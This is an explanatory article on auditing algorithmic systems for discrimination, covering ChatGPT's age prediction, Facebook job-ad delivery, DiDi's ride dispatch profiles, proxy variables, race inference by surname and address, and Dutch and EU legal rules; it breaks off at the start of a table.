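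Adults began complaining during the tests before the launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers stuck in the teenage version but doesn't say how many there were. Its reporter suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers might trigger the error. If so, occupation could affect the prediction even though the system uses no occupation field. The model might predict a lower age for a nurse on night shifts or a teacher who prepares lessons with ChatGPT than for an office worker of the same age. This hypothesis needs testing because OpenAI hasn't said how much weight each signal gets.

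To leave the teenage version, an adult has to prove their age to Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. The document must show the person's full name, date of birth and photograph. OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified someone, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

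Some users objected more to the appeal process than to the error. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote on Reddit, and another threatened to cancel their subscription. These comments show why some people object, but they aren't evidence of how common the objections are.

The appeal can also treat groups unequally, because an adult without a passport or driving licence may have to rely on the selfie, and facial age estimation is less accurate for some groups than for others. Access has also become less certain. In January, OpenAI promised that misplaced users would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to its current help page, verification isn't available to every account, although adults reclassified by an updated prediction can use it at any time.

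An audit should therefore count both the adults in each group who start in the wrong version and those who remain there after appeals. Suppose the model misplaces 2 percent of the adults in each of two groups. If 80 percent of the misplaced adults in the first group get through verification, but only 40 percent in the second do, then 0.4 percent of the first group and 1.2 percent of the second remain in the wrong version.

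### The missing error rates

Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor its help page gives an error rate, overall or by gender, language or country, though such rates are a basic part of judging an age check. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises European Commission guidelines for assessing these methods on accuracy, reliability in everyday conditions, resistance to circumvention, intrusiveness and discrimination. To assess discrimination, a platform has to consider whether the method disadvantages or excludes particular groups, which it can't do properly with only an average error rate.

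Appeals would give OpenAI a misleading estimate of the system's errors. Suppose the system misplaces 2 percent of women and 2 percent of men, and half of the misplaced men appeal but only a quarter of the misplaced women do. Judged by appeals, the error rate would appear twice as high for men. Appeals would also miss nearly all the minors placed in the adult version, because they gain nothing by appealing.

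A better method is to invite a random sample of users across both versions to verify their age, and to make verification easy. OpenAI could then measure both error rates and compare them by declared gender, language and country. People who declined would still be a problem, since a teenager who enjoys the adult version has a reason to decline. The company could report how the results change under different assumptions about those who declined.

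### Buying job adverts to see who is shown them

Facebook's job adverts are easier to audit from outside because anyone can buy one. During *targeting*, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an advert, such as all adults in a country. During *delivery*, Facebook's software then decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will click. An auditor who targets everyone and finds that mostly men saw the advert knows that the difference arose during delivery.

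Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) established this method in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying adverts for several kinds of job in the United States and giving them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, and adverts for taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black.

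The skew could have arisen because men and women reacted differently to the first few adverts they saw, and Facebook's software adjusted delivery in response to their clicks. To test this, the researchers made the images in some adverts almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Delivery was skewed in much the same way. Since nobody could have reacted to the images, Facebook's automated analysis of them must have played a part.

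*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested for gender differences in ad audiences that a company couldn't explain by arguing that fewer women were qualified. It compared ads for pairs of jobs with the same requirements. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and at Instacart, which had many more women. Someone qualified for one job is qualified for the other, so qualifications can't explain a difference between the ads' audiences. The researchers found such differences by gender on Facebook but not on LinkedIn.

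Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, took the method to Europe. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the procedure to Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026:

1. The testers took real vacancies from the job site Indeed.
2. They paid Facebook to publish them with gender-neutral wording and images.
3. After about a week, they checked who had seen each advert.

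In the British test, 96 percent of the people who saw an advert for a mechanic were men, and 95 percent of those who saw one for a nursery nurse were women, according to Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads*. Global Witness repeated the test in other countries, including France and the Netherlands, in 2022 and 2023. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives the combined results. Men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for adverts for male-dominated jobs, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 percent of the audience for adverts for female-dominated jobs, such as preschool teacher.

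Comparing these figures with an even split would be a mistake, because women and men may not use Facebook equally. The auditor should compare the two kinds of advert with each other:

Relative skew = (men ÷ women for advert A) ÷ (men ÷ women for advert B)

The first kind of advert reached about 10 men for every woman, and the second reached 0.27 men for every woman. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows that a man's chance of seeing the first kind, relative to a woman's, was 37 times as high as for the second kind, whatever the mix of people on Facebook.

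A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller gaps need more careful interpretation. Delivery software learns as an advert runs, so a few early clicks by men could steer the rest of the campaign towards men. People who see the same advert are therefore not independent observations. Auditors should run each pair several times, at the same hours and with the same budget, and compare the runs.

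### Whether interest explains the skew

A Facebook spokesperson defended the system to Global Witness, saying that it uses various kinds of information to show people the adverts that will interest them most. More men than women probably would click on an advert for a mechanic, but software that maximises clicks can turn a moderate difference in interest into a much larger difference in who sees the advert.

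An advertiser might pay to show a job advert to 1,000 people from a pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 100 men and 50 women would click on it. If the software can distinguish users only by gender, it gets the most clicks by showing the advert to all the men and none of the women. That produces 100 clicks, while an even split would produce 75. Men are twice as likely to click, yet they get all the exposure, and the 50 women who wanted the job are not shown the advert.

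Real ad delivery software uses data on much more than gender, so it could find many of those 50 women from their other interests. But it also learns from clicks, which can make things worse. If few women see ads for mechanics' jobs, the software has little data on which women want them.

### The Dutch and French findings against Meta

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job adverts to Dutch users. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the case. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reports that the Institute accepted that the outside test created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its advertising algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise it (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination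 in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

According to Bannor, Meta accepted at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. The Institute nevertheless treated the case as indirect rather than direct discrimination.

Bannor said the test had also shown adverts reaching some age groups more than others, but the Institute didn't find age discrimination. She also suspects that people in poorer neighbourhoods see more adverts for manual jobs. This is plausible, but she acknowledged that the test could reveal only the effects of gender and age.

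France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about gender on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The body recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures, according to NDTV. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Meta had disputed the Institute's jurisdiction in the Dutch case.

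Meta also pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job adverts by gender. This helps stop an employer from seeking only male applicants, but it applies only to targeting. Global Witness hadn't targeted its adverts by gender, and their delivery was still skewed.

### Meta's system for narrowing the gap

In the United States, Meta has had to change how it delivers adverts. The Justice Department had accused it of discrimination in housing adverts, and under a 2022 settlement the company built the Variance Reduction System. While a housing advert is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone the advertiser made eligible. If women make up half of the eligible people but only 30 percent of those who have seen the advert, the system adjusts Meta's bids so that more women see it next. It does the same for race, which it has to estimate. Meta later extended the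 system to US job and credit adverts.

The design shows that a company can narrow a gap in delivery without knowing exactly what causes it. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that more people hear about a home or a job. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They found that it reduced the gaps but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. They also note that compliance with the settlement is measured by how often adverts appear, not how many different people see them, and that Meta could meet its targets by showing adverts less to the group that had been seeing them more. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of women and men reached per dollar as well as the difference between their shares.

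### Ride orders assigned by behavioural profile

Global Witness could buy adverts and count who saw them, but nobody outside a ride-hailing company can see which drivers its software considered for an order and passed over. The best public evidence comes from *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a profiling system that DiDi uses in Brazil. Several of the researchers work for DiDi.

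Every two seconds, DiDi's software compares waiting orders with available drivers. For each possible pair, it predicts whether the driver will accept, whether either person will cancel and whether the trip will be completed. It combines these predictions with the value of the order and the pickup cost, then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total.

ProfiLLM adds profiles to these predictions. A language model analyses past orders and groups people by their behaviour. The main experiments used 28 groups of drivers and 49 of passengers. The language model also writes a description of each group, which another model turns into numbers that the dispatcher can look up almost instantly. The labels include "Night-Owl Driver", "High-Cancellation Driver", "High-Value Passenger" and "Hesitant Passenger". The "Hesitant Passenger" group covers 14.8 percent of passengers in the city that Lyu and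 colleagues studied most closely.

Such a label can affect how long someone waits for a ride. In a simplified version of dispatch, the software multiplies each fare by the chance that the trip will be completed, and the order with the highest result gets the driver. A 20-dollar order with a 90 percent chance is worth 18 dollars, and one with a 70 percent chance is worth 14, so if only one driver is nearby, the first passenger gets the car. A 34-dollar order with a 70 percent chance is worth 23.80 and would come before both. People who take short trips or belong to a group that cancels often would tend to wait longer.

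Lyu and colleagues argue that behaviour differs enough between people to justify profiles. The passengers who cancelled most did so on 32.6 percent of their orders, while a much larger group never cancelled, although fares and pickup times were almost the same for both. Chance explains part of that contrast, because the comparison includes passengers with as few as five orders. If every passenger had a 10 percent chance of cancelling each order, 59 percent of those with five orders would never have cancelled, and 8 percent would have cancelled at least twice. The evidence is stronger for passengers with 20 or more orders. Differences between these passengers accounted for 15.8 percent of the variation in cancellations, which is a real pattern but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

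### What DiDi's live test measured

DiDi tested the profiles for 14 days in one Brazilian city, comparing dispatch with and without them. The total value of rides rose by 0.47 percent and the completion rate by 0.33 percent. Passengers were 0.82 percent less likely to give up before a driver accepted, and long pickups became 0.67 percent less common.

In a simulation of the same city, the value of rides had risen by 4.02 percent, more than eight times as much. Lyu and colleagues explain that the simulator used the same model to choose the pairs and to predict how people would react, so the simulation was not an independent test. An auditor who relies on a simulator for group results should expect the same problem. If the model overestimates how often a group cancels, the simulated members of that group will also cancel too often.

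The paper reports its live results only as averages, not for separate groups of drivers or passengers, so it can't show whether some of them earned less or waited longer. Because drivers compete for the same orders, giving one driver a better match can take a fare from another.

ProfiLLM never uses protected characteristics, but Lyu and colleagues concede that commuting hours can correlate with occupation, and frequently visited areas with social and economic status. They also accept that drivers profiled as likely to cancel distant pickups may get fewer such orders and could lose income. They argue that any accurate model would have this effect, and that with ProfiLLM staff can at least see the reason by reading each group's profile, and can check the profile for bias.

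Reading the profiles is a weak check. Suppose women avoid night-time pickups in certain districts because they feel unsafe. A profile that describes its drivers as selective about location after dark would be accurate and wouldn't mention gender, but it could still reduce women's earnings.

Lyu and colleagues also propose comparing incomes, waiting times and orders across the behavioural groups and flagging anything unusual. They describe this auditing as work in progress, even though the profiles have already influenced live orders. It would be useful, but it wouldn't be an audit by gender. For that, DiDi would have to combine the results with the make-up of each behavioural group:

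Change for women = sum over behavioural groups of (share of women in the group × the group's change)

If 40 percent of women drivers but 10 percent of men belong to a behavioural group whose income falls by 10 percent, and nothing else changes, women lose 4 percent on average and men lose 1 percent. This calculation understates the gap if women also lose more than men within that group. Comparing women's and men's incomes directly would avoid the problem.

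DiDi could do so with the test it has already run, by adding gender, age band or home district as an audit label. The test would detect a large harm more easily than a small benefit. If about half of all orders end in a completed trip, a rise of 0.33 percent is about 0.17 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise for one group, DiDi would need about 1.4 million of the group's orders with profiles and as many without. Detecting a fall of two percentage points would take about 10,000 of each. Both figures are based on orders being independent, so the real numbers would be higher.

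### How far outsiders can get without internal data

Outsiders could measure some of ChatGPT's age errors. The account settings show whether ChatGPT treats a user as under 18, so researchers could recruit adults of known age and ask them to check this setting. They would also have to ask whether each person had ever verified their age. Otherwise the survey would count adults who were wrongly treated as minors and then successfully appealed as correctly classified.

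Researchers would need about 3,800 adults in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 2 percent error rate in one group from a 3 percent rate in another. Teenagers could take part with their parents' consent, though families who volunteer may not be typical. Such a survey could show that the system misplaces night-shift workers more often, but not whether the cause was their hours, their topics or the age of their accounts.

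Outside auditors of job adverts depend on the categories that the platform reports, so Global Witness could compare genders and age groups but not ethnic groups. Ali and colleagues got around this by using American voter records that include race, but most countries don't have such records. Outside auditors also see only who was shown an advert, not how much of the skew came from predicted clicks, competing advertisers or the gender field itself.

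Ride dispatch is the hardest of the three to audit. Two researchers who book from the same corner at the same time compete for the same drivers, so one may wait longer only because the other got the nearest car. They could swap places and repeat the test hundreds of times, but new accounts would probably fall into the default group that DiDi uses for people without enough history. Drivers could pool their records and compare earnings, but those records wouldn't include orders the software never offered them.

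In all three cases, outsiders can't run the live system with a field switched off. They can find that women see fewer adverts for mechanic jobs, but they can't tell whether women would see more if Facebook ignored gender, because proxies for gender could maintain the gap. Only the company, or an auditor with access to its system, can compare results with and without the field.

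## How proxy variables mislead an audit

Even an auditor with full access to a system can reach the wrong conclusion if a variable stands in for something else. An *input proxy* still conveys information about a trait to the system after the company has deleted the field for it. A *group proxy* is the auditor's guess at a trait nobody recorded. An *outcome proxy* is something easy to measure that a system predicts in place of what matters, such as a patient's medical costs in place of the patient's health.

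### Inputs that reveal a deleted trait

A service that deletes ethnicity, gender and age may still keep postcode, occupation and hours of use. People of the same ethnicity often live near each other, women and men often do different jobs, and retired people can log in while others are at work. Amsterdam left gender out of Smart Check, for example, but the live pilot still wrongly flagged women more often than men.

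An auditor can measure how much the remaining inputs reveal by trying to predict the deleted trait from them:

1. Collect the trait for a sample of users and keep it away from the live system.
2. Train a model to predict it from exactly the inputs the live system will receive.
3. Test the model on other users and compare it with always guessing the largest group.
4. Remove inputs one at a time, then in pairs, to see which ones the prediction depends on.

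If 70 percent of users are men, a model that predicts gender from the other inputs with 71 percent accuracy is barely better than guessing "man" every time. Accuracy of 95 percent means those inputs largely reveal gender, but it shows only that the live system could use gender. To find out whether the system's decisions differ by gender, the auditor still has to compare routing rates and results for women and men.

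The auditor has to test the inputs together because several weak clues can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose 20 percent of users are over 60, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a certain postcode, a blank occupation field and a habit of logging in on weekday mornings are each four times as common among users over 60 as among younger users. Any one of these clues multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability that a user is over 60 to 50 percent. If the clues are independent within each age group, a user with all three has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent. An auditor who checked each input separately would find none that reliably identifies older users.

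Two inputs can together reveal a trait that neither reveals alone. For example, a service might have equal numbers of nurses and drivers, with half of each group active by day and half by night. If women make up 80 percent of the daytime nurses and night-time drivers, but 20 percent of the night-time nurses and daytime drivers, then women are half of each occupation and half of each shift. Occupation and hours each look harmless, but a model that uses both can predict gender correctly 80 percent of the time. Profiles that combine several habits, such as those DiDi uses to assign rides, therefore need a joint test.

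### A threshold for proxy capacity

Companies that screen their inputs still need to decide how revealing is too revealing. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), published in November, proposes a rule based on *proxy capacity*, the extent to which an input reveals a trait. The auditor divides the input into values or ranges, such as individual occupations or bands of income, and finds the one with the highest share of group members. The input counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

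Threshold = B × π ÷ (1 − π + B × π)

Here π is the group's share of the people in the data, and B, the *Bayes factor*, is how many times as common the value must be inside the group as outside it. If B is 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A fixed limit of 95 percent could miss many proxies for the smaller group, because a value would reach it only if it were about 614 times as common inside the group as outside.

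Sharma applied the rule to a well-known set of US census records, with B at 19:

| Input value | Group | Share of everyone | Threshold | Share among people with this value | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship: husband | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | Almost 100% | Yes |
| Marital status: married | Men | 66.8% | 97.5% | 88.9% | No |
| Occupation: private household service | Women | 33.2% | 90.4% | 94.2% | Yes |
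| Native country: Jamaica | Black | 9.6% | 66.8% | 92.5% | Yes |
| Native country: India | Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 37.9% | 82.1% | Yes |
| Native country: Dominican Republic | Other race | 0.8% | 13.7% | 20.4% | Yes |

Only 242 people worked in private household service, so an average over all occupations could easily hide how much this one reveals about gender. Correlation can also hide a proxy. In one of Sharma's simulations, group members were concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of an input's range. They made up about 78 percent of the people in that band and 20 percent of the whole population, but the correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02. The time of day people use a system could show the same pattern if older people mostly log in during the early afternoon.

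The last row of the table shows a drawback of the rule. Four in five people from the Dominican Republic were not in the "other race" group, so a system that penalised this value would mostly affect people outside the group under test.

The company also chooses B, and that choice can change the result. In census data from California, Sharma used a B of 3, and education counted as a proxy for "some other race". This group made up 11.7 percent of everyone in the data but about 29 percent of people without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28 percent. With a B of 19, the threshold would have been 72 percent and education would have passed. An auditor should ask when and why the company chose its B.

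The rule also tests only one input at a time, as Sharma acknowledges. Inputs that each pass can still identify a group when combined, as in the example of users over 60.

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has a commercial interest in the methods and has applied for patents on some of them. The formula is simple enough for anyone to check, but a lender benefits from a rule that lets it keep useful inputs and set its own threshold.

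### When a correlated input is worth keeping

Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but lenders in the United States generally accept them as legitimate inputs.

An auditor can check whether an input still predicts the outcome among people of the same group. Sharma cites a definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if all its predictive power comes from its link with the group. Suppose people in one postcode default on loans more often than people elsewhere. If White residents default as often as White people elsewhere, and Black residents as often as Black people elsewhere, the postcode predicts defaults only because it reveals race. If residents of both races default more often than people of the same race elsewhere, perhaps because a large local employer closed, the postcode contains other relevant information, but using it could still be indirect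 discrimination. Some laws restrict such inputs directly. Illinois, for example, bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics.

Deleting an input usually reduces accuracy. In the California data, removing education from the model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss is small, but it might differ between groups, so the auditor should measure it for each one.

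Sharma proposes adjusting the input instead of deleting it. A second model calculates a correction from a person's other inputs, and the main model receives the corrected value. One version reduced the highest share of "some other race" at any level of education from 29 to 16 percent and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. But the main model also receives the inputs used to calculate the correction, so a flexible enough model could learn to reverse it and recover the original value. The auditor should therefore repeat the joint test after any adjustment.

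Hiding a trait can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) proves that hiding a trait can leave a bank and both groups of borrowers worse off when the same input means different things for each group. Suppose a bank lends only when it expects at least 60 percent of similar borrowers to repay. Among younger applicants, two-thirds of those who recently changed jobs repay, compared with one-third of those who didn't. Among older applicants, the rates are reversed. If all four groups are the same size, a bank that can't see age expects 50 percent of applicants to repay whether or not they changed jobs, so it lends to nobody. If it could see age, it could lend to younger applicants who changed jobs and older applicants who didn't, which is half of each age group.

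The same paper cites an insurance initiative that eventually increased the gap between women's and men's premiums. This could happen if insurers barred from using gender put more weight on occupation or type of car.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

Auditors need to know which group each person belongs to, but often no one has collected that information. US lenders generally can't collect an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages. LinkedIn has race and ethnicity data for only about 6 percent of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026).

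The usual substitute in the United States is *BISG* (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), which estimates race from census figures on surnames and places:

Probability of a race = P(race given surname) × P(area given race) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

Suppose 70 percent of people with a certain surname are White and 30 percent are Black. One in 10,000 White Americans and six in 10,000 Black Americans live in a certain postcode. Multiplying each group's share by its rate gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White people and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black people, so a person with this surname and postcode has a 1.8 ÷ 2.5 = 72 percent chance of being Black. A newer version of the method, *BIFSG*, adds the first name. If the person's first name is twice as common among White Americans as among Black Americans, the White product doubles to 1.4 and the chance drops to 1.8 ÷ 3.2 = 56 percent.

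Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often untrue, because relatives share surnames and may live near each other.

An auditor can use the estimated probabilities to put each person in the most likely group. Meta does this with a 50 percent threshold in its system for narrowing gaps in advert delivery, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. An auditor can instead weight each person by the probabilities, so that the person with a 72 percent chance of being Black counts as 0.72 of a Black user and 0.28 of a White one. LinkedIn uses weights, so it never assigns anyone a race.

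### Why inferred groups can overstate or understate a gap

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how both methods go wrong. Its examples use two areas with 100 loan applicants each. The richer area has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer area has the reverse. The auditor knows only where people live, so the most likely group is A for everyone in the richer area and B for everyone in the poorer one. The table shows by how many percentage points A's approval rate exceeds B's. The top two rows use the paper's examples, and the third is another invented case.

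| Lender's behaviour | True gap | Most likely group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer area and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves more people in the richer area, but within each area favours B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Treats both areas alike, but approves 80% of A and 60% of B | 20 | 8 | 3 |

In the top row, assigning people to their most likely group makes the gap look two and a half times its true size, because the method counts the 30 successful B applicants in the richer area as A and the 30 rejected A applicants in the poorer area as B. Weighting gives the correct gap in this row because applicants in the same area are treated the same whatever their group.

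The third lender discriminates directly against B, yet both methods almost miss it. An address-based audit can detect differences between areas but is poor at detecting different treatment of neighbours. Surnames help to tell neighbours apart only when the names are strongly associated with a group.

Collecting more data doesn't remove the error that comes from assigning each person to their most likely group. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows that as the sample grows, the estimate converges to the rate for people given that label, which can differ from the rate for people who truly belong to the group. When the rates differ, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

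In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to groups generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold for assignment. Weighting people by their group probabilities tended to understate it. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives an example from an online marketplace for small-business loans, where the gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with BISG weights and 2.3 points with race probabilities based on images. The 2.3-point figure may also be off, since it too relies on inferred race.

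According to Chen and colleagues, a US regulator used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and later research suggested that the method overstated gaps between groups.

Weighting can also make a finding of no difference look more reassuring than it is. LinkedIn used it to compare the quality of recommendations, measured by NDCG, for six racial and ethnic groups and found no statistically significant difference. To protect privacy, its system randomly changes about 5 percent of the self-reported answers and lowers the highest probabilities, which would probably bring the groups' averages even closer together. Every group also scored below 80 percent of the overall average. Osoba and colleagues think this is mainly because the audit covered only members in some US states, so its result may not apply to everyone who uses the recommender.

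### Insurance premiums and North Carolina voters

Measuring these errors requires data with both names and self-reported race, such as North Carolina's voter records. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, March 2026) matched 1.85 million voters with average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. It then ran two regressions, one with self-reported race and one with race inferred by BIFSG. A *regression* estimates the gap between groups after adjusting for other differences.

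The table shows how many dollars higher the average monthly premium was than for White voters. The adjusted figures account for age, gender, and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Stated race | Inferred race | Error | Stated, adjusted | Inferred, adjusted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | −14% | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0% |
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | +29% | 1.74 | 2.27 | +31% |
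| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | −6% | 1.08 | 1.14 | +5% |
| Other | 2.53 | 2.93 | +16% | 1.34 | 1.39 | +3% |

Inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters by almost a third, and adjusting for other factors didn't help. For the other groups, the error after adjustment was 5 percent or less. Because the error differs by group, an auditor can't correct gaps measured with inferred race by applying one standard percentage.

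Two errors push the measured premium gap in opposite directions. The first is that BIFSG mixes the groups. It labelled only 65 percent of Black voters as Black and put 140,072 of them in the White group, and it put 82,036 White voters in the Black group. If these mistakes had been unrelated to premiums, the people labelled Black would have paid $2.08 more than the true White average and the people labelled White $0.37 more, shrinking the gap from $2.66 to $1.71.

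But BIFSG relies on the address, so it is more likely to recognise Black voters in mostly Black areas and to mislabel those in mostly White ones. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, the people it labels Black will disproportionately have high premiums. Xin and colleagues found that labelling errors did vary with the racial make-up of a postcode and remained related to premiums even after adjustment. In the raw figures for Black voters, this relationship between errors and premiums more than cancelled out the effect of mixing.

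The premiums are averages for a standard driver with a clean record, not what these voters paid. Two neighbours of the same age and gender always have the same premium in the data, whatever their race. The study therefore can't show how well inferred race works when an insurer treats neighbours differently, as the invented lender did when it almost escaped detection.

An auditor who has to infer race should ask a sample of users for it directly and use their answers to measure the errors in the inferences. Osoba and colleagues found that volunteers' answers alone weren't a reliable substitute, because statistical corrections for who had volunteered got the direction of a gap right but not its size. Reporting both the weighted gap and the gap based on the most likely group would show how much the method matters, although the true gap can lie outside the range between them, as it does in two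 rows of the lending table.

Auditors also shouldn't use BISG to test whether postcode is a proxy for race, because BISG calculates race partly from the address, which partly determines the result. With other inputs, inferred race can hide a proxy. In one of Sharma's examples, 95 percent of the people within a range of values belong to one group, but the inferred share is only 86 percent.

BISG also depends on US census tables, and many European countries lack comparable data or an agreed set of ethnic categories. Auditors can instead look for unequal treatment without naming the groups in advance. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) used a tool that searches for clusters of similar people whom an algorithm treats differently. Auditors still have to find out whether such a cluster corresponds to a protected group.

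### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

An audit can fail even when the system's inputs are acceptable and the auditor's group labels are perfect, because both the system and the auditor use the wrong outcome. The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), which studied a health-care algorithm that helped decide which patients would get extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm sent fewer Black patients to extra care than their illness justified.

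An audit of prediction errors could approve such a system, or even recommend a change that makes it worse. In a hypothetical group with equal numbers of Black and White patients, all equally ill, anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 gets extra care.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Predicted cost without race | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Extra care? | Yes | Yes |
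| Predicted cost with race | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Extra care? | Yes | No |

Adding race reduces the prediction error from $1,500 to zero for both groups. Neither group would get more accurate predictions if the model treated them as members of the other group. The model therefore meets both fair use conditions, yet every Black patient loses the extra care. If the auditor measured whether ill patients got care, the model would fail both conditions.

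Records of past decisions can also be outcome proxies. In the 1980s, a British medical school used its earlier admissions decisions as the basis for a program to help sort applicants. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's own staff apparently had. An audit that measured the program's accuracy by how often it matched the staff's decisions would have counted this copied bias as accuracy.

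The definition of success can cause the same problem even without past discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, they will arrive late more often because of traffic or public transport problems. A model that predicts lateness perfectly could still reject the employer's best workers.

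Routing systems have many outcomes that are easy to measure but can mislead an audit. For example, a call centre might count short calls as successful, even though some are short because the caller gave up. If older callers give up more often, their queue will look efficient. An auditor can check this by phoning a random sample of callers from each age group and asking whether the company solved their problem.

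A useful test is to compare people from different groups who received the same score. If Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score, the score understates Black patients' needs. The auditor needs a direct measure of illness, such as medical examinations or a count of chronic conditions, but only for a sample of patients.

### Which variables Algorithm Audit would allow

Statistics can show that a variable is a proxy, but someone still has to decide whether to use it. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, asked a five-person committee to make that decision for a model that Rotterdam had used from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for re-examination. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model gave harsher scores to women, parents, young people and people with roommates, among others.

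In its advice, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), the committee considered six of 17 variables usable and the other 11 unusable. The table gives the main ones, with the committee's reasons.

| Variable | Usable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode or neighbourhood | No | Proxy for origin |
| Low literacy | No | Proxy for origin |
| Gender | No | Protected characteristic |
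| ADHD, visits to a psychologist | No | The law may forbid using mental health |
| Sector of work experience | No | The job market changes, so one year's data may not fit the next |
| Assertiveness, professional appearance | No | Subjective judgement by an official |
| Age | Yes | Distinctions by age are common and can have good reasons |
| Missed appointments with the city | Yes | Relevant to whether the person is cooperating |

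The committee therefore accepted age but not gender, occupation or location. It considered a simpler rule that would exclude only traits people can't change, but decided this wouldn't work. People can't change their age, yet the city has good reason to exempt those above pension age from re-examination. People can move house in principle, but many can't afford to, and their postcode can reveal their origin.

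The committee also allowed household type, including whether someone lives with a roommate. Young people and people with roommates were among those the Rotterdam model treated more harshly, so a city that followed the advice could still reproduce some of the same gaps. A list of approved variables also doesn't show what they reveal in combination, so the city would need to run the joint test on the six usable ones and compare the results by group.

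To prevent feedback loops, the committee recommended rotating the profiles and always re-examining some people chosen at random.

Other organisations would not allow such profiling at all. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. El Aazani and colleagues consider it acceptable under strict conditions, and their list assumes that re-examination is a stressful check based on suspicion. They would allow more variables if a city used re-examination mainly to help people correct mistakes. For example, the city could use low literacy to find people who need help with the forms.

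## Which audits the law requires

No law in the European Union or the United States requires every company to run a fairness audit before it routes users by gender, age, occupation or location. Discrimination law can make the outcome unlawful, but it mostly leaves companies to decide whether to check for problems in advance. Some laws do require checks beforehand, depending on what the system decides. They cover parts of hiring, credit, insurance and welfare, but rarely film sites, chatbots or call-centre queues.

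*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, allows companies to use sensitive data to look for bias in any kind of AI system. It also states that this permission does not oblige them to look.

The main rules in December 2026 are:

| Rule | Who it covers | Required check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
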